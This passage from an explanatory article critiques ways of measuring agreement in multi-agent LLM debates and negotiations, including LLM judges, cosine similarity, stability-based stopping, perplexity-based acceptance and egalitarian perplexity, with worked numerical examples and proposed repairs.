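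In the same study, an LLM judge that had to predict premature consensus one round ahead was right in about 53% of debates, slightly less than the 56% that a system would get by never issuing a warning. A statistical model that tracked only disagreement, changes of answer and stated confidence, without reading the messages, was right in about 66%. Prediction is harder than detection, so a judge may still be good at recognizing an agreement that has already happened. But the result is a reason to record who changed their answer and when, rather than rely on a judge alone.

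Anyone who checks a judge against people should report its two error rates separately. Suppose 80 of 100 negotiations ended in agreement, and the judge returns YES on 78 of those 80 and on 8 of the 20 failures. It is right 90% of the time, but it misses 40% of the failures and reports an agreement rate of 86% instead of 80%.

### Comparing the texts as vectors

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text. Encoders, the models that produce embeddings, aim to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them:

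cosine similarity = (A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + … + AₙBₙ) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖),

where ‖A‖ is the length of A, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If A is (3, 4) and B is (4, 3), the top line is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling every number in B would leave the result unchanged, because only direction counts. The score can run from −1 to 1.

Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder to compare each student's initial opinion with the proposal the pair finally accepted. The average similarity was 0.70 when ChatGPT 4.0 wrote the proposals, 0.61 for AI21 Jamba and 0.58 for Mistral Large 2. They conclude that ChatGPT's proposals stayed closer to what the students first thought. This is a reasonable use of the score, since the students had already voted on whether they agreed. The score would have been a poor test of agreement, because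 a cut-off of 0.65 would have rejected a typical accepted proposal from two of the three models.

The paper also plots the scores round by round, apparently for proposals that the students had turned down. First proposals averaged about 0.75 for ChatGPT and Jamba and a little over 0.60 for Mistral, each higher than the same model's average for accepted proposals. If the plot covers only rejected proposals, higher similarity was not associated with acceptance.

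Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles interpret a score of −1 as complete opposition between an opinion and a proposal, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. People who take opposite sides on a question are still talking about the same subject, often in the same words. The problem is easiest to see with the crudest kind of embedding, where each number is the count of one word. The table compares two sentences with "Volunteers will open the library on Sunday afternoons."

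| Second sentence | Words in common | Cosine similarity | Compatible with the first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers will not open the library on Sunday afternoons | 8 | 0.94 | No |
| Unpaid helpers can run it after lunch each Sunday | 1 | 0.12 | Yes |

The contradiction scores 0.94 because only the word "not" differs, and the paraphrase scores 0.12 because only "Sunday" matches. Modern encoders handle paraphrases far better than word counts do, but before using one to detect agreement, researchers need to check that it also separates a sentence from its negation. A simple test is to negate one agent's final statement and see how far the score falls. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles did not run this test, though they caution that cosine similarity may miss qualitative aspects of agreement.

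Similarity also depends on how the task is worded. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) had groups of language models discuss online comments and give each one a short thematic label. They measured the overlap between the models' labels with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing for gaps. For three models after four rounds, the average overlap was 0.77 when the prompt opened with a formal definition of a label, and 0.36 when it asked for a summary from a social scientist's perspective. A threshold chosen under one prompt would therefore give misleading results under the other. Parfenova and colleagues also tracked cosine similarity between embeddings, which they interpret as alignment in wording.

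The same doubt applies to the high average similarity in the debates of *The Social Laboratory*. It is good evidence that the agents ended up writing similar things, but it doesn't show whether they accepted the same conclusion. The doubt matters more when similarity is also used to steer the agents, as in the negotiations run by Zhang's group at Peking University.

### Waiting to see whether the answer lasts

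A vote, a verdict or a similarity score measures agreement at one moment, and agents that keep talking may change their positions. The stopping rule in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* guards against this by waiting for an answer to last. The paper's example of a majority moving from 17 to 13 is an illustration rather than a recorded run, and the paper's measurements are only indirect evidence that such reversals happen.

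In one experiment, after the small model Llama 3.1-8B saw the reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, it changed its answer on 17 of 100 grade-school math problems, 64 of 100 multiple-choice exam questions and 70 of 90 competition problems. When DeepSeek-R1 saw Llama's reasoning, it changed its answer on 1, 1 and 10 problems in those sets, respectively. These results show that a weak model is volatile, but individual agents can change their answers without changing the majority answer.

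The more informative experiment varied how many rounds agreement had to last before discussion stopped. Three models worked on the grade-school problems, and at least two had to give the same answer. Stopping after one round of agreement produced correct answers 85% of the time, and requiring two rounds raised this to about 98%. Requiring three or four brought no further gain, although the average time per problem rose from 4.8 seconds with one round to 9.7 with four. The 13-point difference suggests that a little more discussion corrected a wrong early majority on roughly one problem in eight.

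*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* compares the agents' initial majority with their final answer. In 20.7% of runs, a wrong initial majority gave way to a right final answer, and in 3.6% a right majority gave way to a wrong one. So the final answer differed from the initial majority in at least 24% of runs, not counting any that moved from one wrong answer to another. Whether runs improved or got worse depended heavily on the subject. On medical questions, 56.2% went from wrong to right and 0.4% from right to wrong. On ethical judgments, which are the closest of these tasks to a dispute over values, only 3.25% improved and 12.25% got worse.

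The ethics result casts doubt on the idea that longer discussion makes an agreement better as well as firmer. The proofs behind the stopping rule assume that an agent shown several answers will produce one at least as good as the best of them. This assumption seems roughly right for grade-school math, but it can't hold in the ethics discussions where most agents began with the right answer and the group finished with the wrong one.

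A stability test also needs a way to tell whether an answer has changed since the last round. An exact match is enough for numbers, but the options for free text are again embeddings or an LLM judge, with the errors already described. The result also depends on how "unchanged" is defined. Parfenova and colleagues define stability in one place as the share of outputs identical to the previous round's, and in another as the share of words kept. An agent that changes one word of a five-word label scores 0% by the first definition and 80% by the second.

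Positions can also be stable without being shared. When Chen and colleagues told both agents in a pair to be stubborn, each tended to hold its own number and wait for the other to move, so they reached no agreement. Agreement in a negotiation therefore requires both agents to give the same answer and keep giving it. A majority of two out of three may be enough for a math problem, but in a negotiation it would leave one party with a deal it had refused.

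The test requires at least one more exchange after the agents seem to have agreed. Anantaprayoon and colleagues end a negotiation at the judge's first YES, so their transcripts cannot show how many of the agreements would have lasted another turn.

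## How perplexity-based acceptance is computed and where it fails

Zhang and colleagues proposed perplexity-based acceptance in June 2025 to score the negotiations between their cultural agents without votes, judges or extra rounds of talk. It is based on the idea that as two agents approach a consensus, the difference between how surprising each finds the other's answer should shrink. But that difference can also shrink when each agent finds the other's answer more surprising than before.

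### From two answers to one percentage

Each agent gives an answer at the start of the negotiation and another at the end. To score a pair of answers, the agents exchange roles. Agent A receives the input that agent B had, and the evaluator looks up the probability A gives to each token of B's answer. B does the same with A's answer. This produces two perplexities:

P_A = A's perplexity on B's answer, given B's input

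P_B = B's perplexity on A's answer, given A's input.

P_A is therefore how surprising A finds B's answer when A stands in B's place. The rest is arithmetic:

gap = |P_A − P_B|

acceptance ratio = final gap / initial gap

score = share of topics with an acceptance ratio below 1.

Suppose P_A is 12 and P_B is 6 at the start, and they are 5 and 4.5 at the end. The gap falls from 6 to 0.5, so the ratio is about 0.08 and the topic counts as a consensus. If 80 of 100 topics pass, the score is 80%.

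The threshold and the share appear only in the paper's appendix. The main text defines the ratio and says that the experiments report its mean across topics, but the results table gives percentages. These are 83.88% for the paper's own negotiation method and 38.87% and 41.00% for the two competing methods. A lower ratio is better, so if these were mean ratios, the competing methods would have done better. The paper claims that its own method did best, which fits only the appendix's definition, where a higher share is better.

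The appendix is unclear about how the score is computed. It says the agents regenerate each other's responses with the temperature set to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens, and at 0 it always picks the likeliest one. That setting would matter if A wrote a new answer in B's place, but the formula scores the answer B actually wrote. If A scored that answer at temperature 0, any token that wasn't A's top choice would have zero probability, making the perplexity infinite. The sensible interpretation is that A scores B's existing text with its ordinary probabilities. The appendix also doesn't specify how much of the earlier conversation the "input" includes, which affects what the score means.

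### What the measure has going for it

The measure requires neither payoffs nor a judge. Anyone with the agents' weights and the transcripts can compute it with four scorings per topic, and should get the same result apart from small numerical differences between machines.

Other researchers also use perplexity to infer which text a model favors. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) used BrainBench, a test that pairs original abstracts with altered versions, and counted the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice. Perplexity is suitable here because a single model scores two versions of the same abstract, and there is a right answer to check the choice against. Perplexity-based acceptance, by contrast, compares two models on two different texts, with no right answer.

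The formula should work best when the agents start with unequal perplexities on each other's answers and end up writing similar things. In the example above, A's perplexity on B's answer was initially much higher than B's on A's, and by the end both were fairly low. The formula correctly accepts that negotiation, but it also accepts much worse ones.

### Two negotiations that get the wrong verdict

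Both of the negotiations in this table are invented to test the formula.

| | P_A and P_B at the start | P_A and P_B at the end | Initial gap | Final gap | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both more surprised | 12 and 6 | 20 and 19 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 | Consensus |
| Both less surprised | 10 and 9.5 | 4 and 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | No consensus |

In the top row, each agent has higher perplexity on the other's final answer than on the other's opening answer, and B's perplexity more than triples. The negotiation still passes because the two perplexities end up almost equal. In the bottom row, both perplexities fall sharply, but the negotiation fails because A's falls a little less than B's.

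The formula gets these cases wrong because the gap measures whether the agents are equally surprised. Agents can be equally surprised by texts they both reject, and they may hold opposite views even when the gap is zero. Measuring the distance between the agents' positions avoids this problem. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) has agents give numerical forecasts and measures consensus by how much the variance of those forecasts falls between rounds. A variance of zero means that the agents gave the same forecast.

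The gap also depends on how predictable the texts are overall. If both perplexities fall by a fifth, so does the gap between them, and the ratio is 0.8. So anything that makes both final answers easier to predict by the same proportion produces a pass, even if it has nothing to do with agreement, and anything that makes them harder to predict by the same proportion produces a fail. Plainer wording or stock phrases, for example, could produce a pass.

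### Predicting an opponent without accepting its view

The role exchange creates a different problem. Zhang and colleagues describe the task as producing the response intended for the other agent, and the formula gives A the input that B had. In their negotiations, each agent's instructions include a description of its culture. The English-speaking agent's description, for example, lists individual liberty as the foundation of society and censorship as something the culture rejects. If B's input includes B's description, then A has been told to speak as B while its probabilities are measured, and a low perplexity would show only that A can play B's part.

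Fine-tuning limits this somewhat. A's weights still carry the values of the country it was trained to represent, and those values may make B's answer less likely even when A has B's instructions. But the score then reflects only the values that a change of instructions can't override, so a model that is better at playing an assigned role would appear more accepting.

The earlier conversation can add to the confusion if the final input includes the transcript, because A has seen B state its case several times and can predict B's closing answer partly by copying phrases from the transcript. In the group's published example on whether parents should control their children's upbringing, the English-speaking agent ends by praising "a harmonious coexistence of individual freedoms and cultural traditions", a phrase its opponent had used in the last round. An agent with that round in its input could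 easily predict the phrase, whether or not it agreed with the sentiment.

These objections follow from how the measure is defined. A fairly simple test would be to give A its own instructions instead of B's, leave out the transcript, and see whether the scores stay the same.

### Models with different scales

Subtracting one agent's perplexity from the other's assumes that a perplexity of 5 means the same thing for both. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), a paper on simulating people with language models, warns that perplexity has no universal scale because it depends on the subject matter, the model's vocabulary and how the model splits text into tokens. Values are therefore comparable only within a fixed setup.

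Zhang's group avoids part of this problem by building all its agents from Llama 3.3 70B, so they share the same vocabulary and tokens. Fine-tuning can still put their perplexities on different scales. Each agent trained for ten passes over data from its own country, and an agent whose data contained more uniform answers might become more confident in general. It would then tend to have low perplexity on text like its training data and possibly very high perplexity on other text.

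If two agents' perplexity scales differ, even identical answers can fail the test. Suppose P_A is 8 and P_B is 11 at the start, a gap of 3, and both agents finish with the same sentence. If A gives it a perplexity of 4 and B gives it 8, the gap is 4 and the ratio is 1.33, so under the formula they have not reached consensus. This example, too, is derived from the formula, and whether the cultural agents differ that much is an open question. Measuring their perplexity on a common set of neutral texts could settle it. If one agent has higher perplexity on nearly all of them, its scale is different.

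### Small gaps and the pass mark

Dividing by the initial gap causes trouble when that gap is small. If the agents start with perplexities of 6.0 and 6.1 and finish with 6.0 and 6.3, the gap has tripled and the negotiation fails, though one perplexity rose by only 0.2. If the initial gap is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined. Agents that understood each other well from the beginning therefore have little room to improve, and a small change can make them fail.

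A tiny initial gap distorts the share of passes less than it would distort an average. If nine of ten topics have a ratio of 0.5 and the tenth has a ratio of 20 because its initial gap was tiny, the mean ratio is 2.45, which suggests that negotiation drove the agents apart, even though 90% of the topics pass. Counting passes is better here, but it ignores the size of each change. A gap that falls from 10 to 9.9 counts the same as one that falls from 10 to 0.1, so negotiations that barely change anything can still score highly.

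The score also has a chance level of 50%. If negotiation had no systematic effect on the gap, the initial and final gaps for a topic would be interchangeable. Swapping them inverts their ratio, for example from 0.5 to 2, so for any two unequal gaps, one order passes and the other fails. Both orders are equally likely, so half of all topics would pass without any movement toward agreement. Over 100 independent topics, the score would fall between about 40% and 60% roughly 95% of the time.

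A score of 55% is weak evidence of anything, and a score below 50% means gaps widened more often than they narrowed. A score far above 50% shows that something is consistently narrowing the gap, but that could be a change in the texts' length or wording.

### Why averaging over tokens doesn't remove the effect of length

Zhang and colleagues chose perplexity to correct for length, but averaging corrects only for the number of tokens. Later tokens are still usually easier to predict because the model has more context.

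Suppose the first ten tokens of an answer each have a negative log-probability of 3, and each later token has a negative log-probability of 1. A 20-token answer then averages 2, for a perplexity of 7.4, while a 100-token answer averages 1.2, for a perplexity of 3.3. The longer answer has less than half the perplexity even though its first ten tokens are just as improbable.

*Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in GPT-2-large's perplexities for 2,786 passages from good and featured Wikipedia articles. The researchers expected fairly similar values because the passages were all well written, but most passages shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, with a very wide spread. Perplexity fell as passages got longer and became relatively stable only above about 100 tokens.

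One of their examples shows how context can lower perplexity. A sentence about the emperor Nero's rulings had a perplexity of 77.3 by itself, and the next sentence, about his obsession with popularity, had one of 187.9. Together they had a perplexity of 60.6, lower than either alone. Averaging their separate log-probabilities would have given about 107, so the second sentence's perplexity must have fallen to around 40 once the model had read the first.

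Extra context can lower perplexity even when it makes no sense. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) reports a perplexity of 17.21 for a short Chinese sentence. Adding a long string of nonsense words in front of it lowered the perplexity of the whole text to 5.85.

These experiments used much older models than Llama 3.3 70B, and Wang and colleagues scored passages without a prompt. Zhang's agents see a question and instructions before the answer, so its opening tokens should be less surprising, and the effect of length is probably smaller. It could still matter because the methods that Zhang's group compares change the length of their answers by different amounts. In the paper's one full case study, on whether leaders should publicly criticize another country's immigration policies, the answers have roughly these lengths:

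| Method | Initial answers | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, where each agent revises its answer once | 300 and 170 words | 50 and 55 words |
| The paper's negotiation method | 65 and 75 words | 30 and 60 words |

Consultancy's answers shrink much more. If shorter answers have higher perplexities, both of its perplexities would tend to rise by the end, and so would the gap between them. Consultancy would then fail more often simply because its answers are shorter. The answers from the other competing method, a multi-round debate, also shrink on this topic. The negotiation method has the same disadvantage to a lesser degree, since one of its answers roughly halves in length.

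This is only a possible explanation for part of the difference in scores. One topic isn't enough to establish how long the answers usually were, and unequal lengths at the start could widen the initial gap and move the ratio in the opposite direction. The group released its code and data, so another team could ask every method for answers of the same length and recompute the scores. Until then, comparisons between methods on this measure are less reliable than the large score differences suggest.

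### Wording that matters more than the answer

Perplexity also responds to wording that has little to do with the view expressed. Wang and colleagues found that removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity of their passages from 169.3 to 279.5. In a comparison with slightly different filtering, repeating the last ten tokens of each passage nine times lowered it from 412.0 to 6.1. Negotiators who keep repeating "mutual respect and dialogue" could lower their perplexities in the same way, though to a lesser degree.

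More recent models are also sensitive to word choice. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper about hiding detectable signals in generated text, used Gemma 4 31B to score ordinary and watermarked passages of 200 tokens. The watermark steers the writing model away from its most likely tokens, and it raised the median perplexity from 4.22 to 9.58. The paper reports perplexity only because that is customary in its field, and describes other measures of text quality as more reliable.

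The word that decides the question may hardly affect the score. Suppose B's answer is 50 tokens long and begins with "No", and A gives that word a probability of 1%. If A had given it 50% instead, the answer's perplexity would have been only about 8% lower, because the difference is spread over 50 tokens. A may easily predict the tokens after "No", since they only have to be a plausible continuation of a negative answer.

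This could matter in the immigration case, where, under the consultancy method, one agent's final answer starts with "Yes, heads of state should speak out" and the other's with "No, heads of state should not publicly criticize". Both then discuss sovereignty, dialogue and justice in similar language. A human reader would notice the contradiction immediately, but perplexity averages over all the tokens, so the language the answers share gets most of the weight. This dilution follows from the formula, whereas the effects of punctuation, repetition and watermarking are published results about perplexity in general.

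### A repaired version

Most of the arithmetic problems disappear if evaluators stop subtracting one agent's perplexity from the other's. They can instead report how each agent's average log-likelihood changes:

change for A = ln(P_A at the start) − ln(P_A at the end)

change for B = ln(P_B at the start) − ln(P_B at the end).

A positive number means that the other side's answer has become less surprising to that agent. The two invented negotiations now get sensible results:

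| | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|
| Both more surprised | −0.51 | −1.15 |
| Both less surprised | +0.92 | +1.15 |

The signs are right, the sizes are visible, and a small initial gap no longer causes trouble. Reporting the agents separately also reveals a negotiation in which one side's answer became more predictable to its opponent and the other side's didn't. Different scales matter less, because each model is compared only with itself. If all of B's perplexities are twice as high as they should be, the factor of two cancels out. (Blair and Larson's egalitarian perplexity also scores each party separately, but on one shared statement.)

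The formula doesn't specify how to exchange the roles or correct for the effects of length and wording. A should keep its own instructions during the exchange, so that the score reflects how likely A would be to give B's answer. Evaluators can control for length by asking for answers of a fixed size. They can also score the same answers with the original Llama model, before any cultural fine-tuning, and subtract its change in average log-likelihood from A's. If A's rises by 0.92 and the original model's rises by 0.80, only 0.12 of the improvement is specific to A. The rest comes from text that is easier for any similar model to predict.

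Evaluators also have to decide whether to include the transcript in A's input when they score B's answers. Without the transcript, A's weights and input stay the same, so any change in the score must come from B's answer. The change then measures how far that answer has moved toward something A would be likely to write. To find out whether the conversation also changed A's reaction, evaluators can score B's final answer with and without the transcript. In the example, the total rise of 0.92 in A's score might consist of 0.30 from the new answer and 0.62 from adding the transcript. The 0.62 could reflect persuasion or copying, so evaluators should not report it as acceptance without further evidence.

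A last check, borrowed from the paired abstracts in BrainBench, would deal with the diluted "No". The evaluators write two versions of B's final answer that differ only in the position they take, such as "leaders should publicly criticize" and "leaders should not publicly criticize", and compare the likelihoods A assigns to them. Length and style are nearly the same in both, so they can't explain much of the difference. If A assigns both versions about the same likelihood, a rise in its log-likelihood for B's answer is weak evidence that A's position has changed.

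## Using likelihood to judge one shared statement

Blair and Larson score a single statement for every party instead of comparing two different answers. Their measure, egalitarian perplexity, is the highest perplexity the statement has for any party. It avoids several faults of the gap-based measure, but it still assumes that people endorse statements to which a model assigns high probability, and the evidence for that is weak.

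### Scoring a statement by its worst-placed party

The evaluator gives a language model the issue and one party's opinion, and instructs it to write a statement reflecting only that opinion. The evaluator then computes the average log-likelihood the model assigns to the existing statement, rather than generating a new one, and converts it to a perplexity. The evaluator repeats this for each party and uses the highest perplexity as the statement's score, so lower scores are better.

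Suppose three parties consider two statements:

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Egalitarian perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 8 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Statement Y | 14 | 15 | 16 | 16 |

Y wins because its highest perplexity is 16 and X's is 30. Parties 1 and 2 both have lower perplexity on X, so a majority vote would choose X. Averaging the log-likelihoods across the parties would also choose X, with a typical perplexity of 12.9 against 15.0 for Y. Blair and Larson take their rule from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare under them. The rule suits a statement that everyone is supposed to accept, but it ignores every party except the worst-off, so a third statement with perplexities of 3, 4 and 16 would only tie with Y.

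Since all the parties share one model and one text, differences in vocabulary and length can't favor one party over another, but length can still affect comparisons between statements. The score also has no threshold for acceptance, so ranking one statement above another doesn't show that any party would accept either.

### An experiment with three questions

Blair and Larson took the opinions they used from the dataset of the Habermas Machine, a system that writes a common statement for people who disagree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the system and tested it on people in the UK, as they describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Blair and Larson grouped the dataset's questions by similarity and chose one from each of three groups: whether this is a golden age of democracy, whether the UK's ties to Europe should be stronger, and whether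 it is okay to use animals for food. Each question came with opinions from four or five people.

They compared five ways of producing a statement:

- Beam search builds the statement token by token. At each step it keeps the four partial statements with the best scores for their worst-placed party.
- Finite lookahead examines continuations of up to four tokens, with two options for each token. It adds the first token of the best continuation and then looks ahead again.
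- Best-of-4 writes four complete statements and keeps the one with the lowest egalitarian perplexity.
- The prompted Habermas Machine follows the original system's procedure with an ordinary model, including one round of critiques.
- The original Habermas Machine's statement comes from the dataset. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, wrote it.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the statements for the first four methods, represented every party and computed all the scores. The results are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

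| Method | Democracy | Europe | Animals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 3.22 | 2.66 | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.29 | 3.83 | 4.43 | 4.18 |
| Best-of-4 | 8.57 | 6.70 | 3.77 | 6.35 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 10.58 | 10.39 | 8.03 | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 17.18 | 15.71 | 14.18 | 15.69 |

Beam search did best on every question. The original Habermas Machine did worst, and Blair and Larson suggest this may be because a different model wrote its statements. If so, the score partly measures how closely a statement resembles Llama's own writing.

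Another possible reason is that the original system's statement about eating animals repeats one participant's opinion almost word for word. That participant's prompt should make the statement very easy to predict, so an average over the parties would have rewarded the copying. Taking the worst party's value prevents this, which is a strength of the measure.

### Selecting and evaluating with the same score

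Beam search, finite lookahead and best-of-4 all use the parties' likelihoods to choose their text, while the two versions of the Habermas Machine don't. The experiment is therefore a useful check that the search methods find text with low perplexity, but it can't show that their statements are more acceptable.

Blair and Larson's appendix shows that best-of-50 selection beat the Habermas procedure on egalitarian perplexity only because it selected on that measure. With Gemma 2 9B as both writer and evaluator, a single unselected statement had an average egalitarian perplexity of 18.59, and the Habermas procedure with one candidate scored 15.54. With 50 candidates, picking the statement with the lowest perplexity reduced the first figure to 7.43. The Habermas procedure stayed at 15.55 because it picks its candidates by a different criterion.

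The appendix also includes two more independent checks. Llama rescored the statements Gemma wrote, and GPT-4.1, acting as an LLM judge, ranked them on behalf of each party. The judge's score for a method is its worst rank across the parties, from 1 to 6, averaged over five questions with three seeds each.

| Method | Worst rank from GPT-4.1 | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
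| Best-of-50 | 3.33 | 7.43 | 7.58 |
| Best-of-10 | 4.33 | 9.03 | 7.67 |
| Beam search | 5.07 | 7.84 | 10.16 |
| Best-of-5 | 5.33 | 9.75 | 7.67 |
| Habermas procedure | 5.40 | 17.11 | 12.48 |
| Finite lookahead | 5.80 | 8.01 | 8.49 |

Best-of-50 ranks first in all three columns. The judge's ranks also improve steadily from best-of-5 to best-of-10 to best-of-50, which is the paper's best evidence that selecting by likelihood improves more than the likelihood score. Among the beam search settings, keeping four partial statements is best and keeping eight is worst, according to both GPT-4.1 and Gemma's perplexity.

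The judge and Gemma's perplexity disagree about finite lookahead, which ranks third on perplexity and last for the judge. Its average of 5.80 means that in 12 of the 15 runs, GPT-4.1 put it last for at least one party. Beam search ranks second when Gemma computes the perplexities and fifth when Llama does, so part of its advantage seems specific to the model that guided the search. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between the judge and perplexity is about 0.54 for Gemma and 0.67 for Llama. With so few methods, either correlation could easily be due to chance, and an LLM judge is also an imperfect check.

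On the Europe question, finite lookahead's statement ends with three sentences that begin with "Let's", including "Let's put the past behind us". Such repetition lowers the statement's perplexity for every party, whether or not anyone likes it.

A larger test used one seed and 41 parties with opinions on improving Bowling Green and Warren County. Beam search again had the lowest egalitarian perplexity, 3.29, with a statement about affordable housing, public transportation, mental health, roads and inclusiveness. The prompted Habermas Machine scored 14.08 with more specific proposals, such as traffic cameras, arts education and protection for tenants. Specific proposals are harder to predict, so the score tends to favor vaguer ones. People may all accept a vague statement because it has little content, but such a consensus won't resolve much of their disagreement.

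### A low score for a statement that contradicts a party

The clearest failure is on the democracy question. One participant wrote that this is a golden age because democracy belongs to the people. The published statement from beam search begins, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". The three runs averaged 3.22 with little spread, so this participant's perplexity on the statement must have been below 4. That is far better than the worst-party score of any statement from the Habermas Machine, yet the participant would presumably reject the statement.

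As with the gap-based measure, averaging over tokens gives little weight to the word that matters, "not", because it is one token among several dozen. Most of the opening clause repeats the question.

The profile may still affect the likelihood the model assigns to that word. In a separate check, Blair and Larson swapped single words in short texts and measured how much a profile changed the likelihood of each token, compared with an empty profile. For a person who favors stricter gun control, the biggest change came at the swap between "less" and "more" strict, about 2.1 standard deviations above the average token. For a "morning" profile, swapping spaghetti for pancakes gave a change 4.3 standard deviations above average. The check used only a handful of handwritten examples. The calculation also drops the sign, so it shows that the profile changed the word's likelihood, but not whether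 the change was in the right direction.

Egalitarian perplexity might improve if it subtracted a statement's log-likelihood under an empty profile, as the same check does. Suppose a bland statement has an average log-likelihood of −1.0 for its worst-placed party and −0.9 with no opinion in the prompt, while a more specific statement has −1.5 and −2.0. Their egalitarian perplexities are 2.7 and 4.5, so the bland statement wins. But the party's opinion made the bland statement slightly less likely and the specific one considerably more likely. After subtraction, the scores are −0.1 and +0.5, and the specific statement wins.

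### Whether likelihood tracks endorsement

Blair and Larson compared likelihood with human ratings using an existing dataset, in which 42 people had written their opinions on abortion and rated five statements from 1 to 5 for agreement. They gave Llama each person's opinion and had it score the five statements as paraphrases of that opinion. They then correlated the average log-likelihoods with the person's ratings. The correlation rose as Llama received more of the opinion, but they describe it as "still somewhat low" even with the full text, and their chart's scale ends at 0.4.

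The correlation gives some support for using likelihood, but not enough to justify the measure, because it concerns how one person ranks several statements. Egalitarian perplexity also compares people to determine which party is worst off. A person with an unusual writing style might have high perplexity on every ordinary statement and so decide the score each time, despite being no less satisfied than the others. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* questions the assumption that one person's strength of preference can be weighed directly against another's. The Habermas Machine avoids this assumption by combining predicted rankings.

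Training a model on preferences doesn't reliably fix the problem. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tested preference-trained models on pairs of answers where people had preferred one. Most of the leading models gave the preferred answer the higher likelihood less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Blair and Larson recommend this kind of training for the models that represent each party, so the result is directly relevant to their method.

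A likely explanation is that people don't always write what they would vote for. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) tested this with Qwen and Llama models, using forum answers that people had both written and voted on. Giving more weight to the preferred answers improved the models' fit to people's votes on new answers, but lowered the likelihood the models gave to new human-written answers. Favoring the unpopular answers also lowered that likelihood, and worsened the fit to votes. A measure of endorsement should predict whether a party would like a statement, but egalitarian perplexity measures how likely the party would be to write it.

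Likelihood also changes with style, even when the content stays the same. *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025) compared the log-probabilities of sentences before and after moving a phrase, and found that models' word-order preferences largely match people's. "Volunteers will open the small library by the station on Sundays" commits everyone to the same thing as "Volunteers will open on Sundays the small library by the station", but a model will probably assign them different likelihoods. This sensitivity to wording is useful when measuring fluency but can distort a measure of agreement.

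Such faults can go unnoticed on ordinary sentences. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) tested two ways of estimating sentence probability against people's judgments of sentences. One method did at least as well as the other on ordinary sentences but failed badly on synthetic sentences chosen to make models disagree. Beam search also looks for text with an extreme score, so a correlation measured on ordinary statements may not hold for the statements it finds.

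### Asking people directly

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by asking participants directly. Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a private opinion, 65 words long on average. The Habermas Machine generated 16 candidate statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose a winner. Participants saw several statements produced this way and answered the question "do you personally agree with this statement?" on a seven-point scale. They also rated the quality of each argument, regardless of their own opinion, and ranked the statements. They then criticized the winning statement, and the system revised it.

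In one experiment, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a participant whom the researchers had trained and paid to mediate. People preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed its statements more strongly and rated them higher for quality.

Human ratings have their own biases. The system's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, and length affected the rankings and both kinds of rating. The difference in endorsement remained after the researchers controlled for length. They also ran an experiment to check whether people liked revised statements only because they had spent time criticizing the earlier ones. The system ignored the critiques when writing some of the revised statements, and people preferred the ones that took their critiques into account.

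Tessler and colleagues point out that people may sincerely endorse a statement because it came from a fair process rather than because it matches their view. They therefore asked participants for their position on each issue before and after the discussions. In the first main set of participants, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read and rated one another's opinions, with no mediation, agreement within groups didn't change. Separate questions can distinguish between liking a statement, thinking it well argued and changing one's mind, which a single likelihood score cannot do.

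Asking people every time is expensive, but a model trained on their answers can predict new ones. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that the Habermas Machine's ranking model, with 1.4 billion parameters, outperformed a much larger prompted model, mainly because it was trained on human preferences for this task. Where such data exist, a model trained to predict ratings is a better starting point than the likelihood of a text.

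Researchers could also test egalitarian perplexity itself using the participant feedback that Tessler and colleagues released. Blair and Larson already use the opinions from the same project. Researchers could compute each participant's perplexity on the statements that the participant rated, then check how often the person with the highest perplexity in a group also endorsed the statement least. In a group of five with no ties, guessing would be right 20% of the time.

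## How consistency of stated values is scored

Value self-consistency, which Zhang and colleagues report alongside perplexity-based acceptance, is meant to detect when an agent has accepted a statement but abandoned the values it set out to defend. The score depends on both the list of values and how they are labeled.

### Schwartz's ten basic values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz looked for basic values that people in every society would recognize, and in 1992 he proposed ten. He identified them from questionnaires completed by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries, according to *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). The table shortens the definitions that *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave to the models it tested.

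| Value | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break social norms |
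| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

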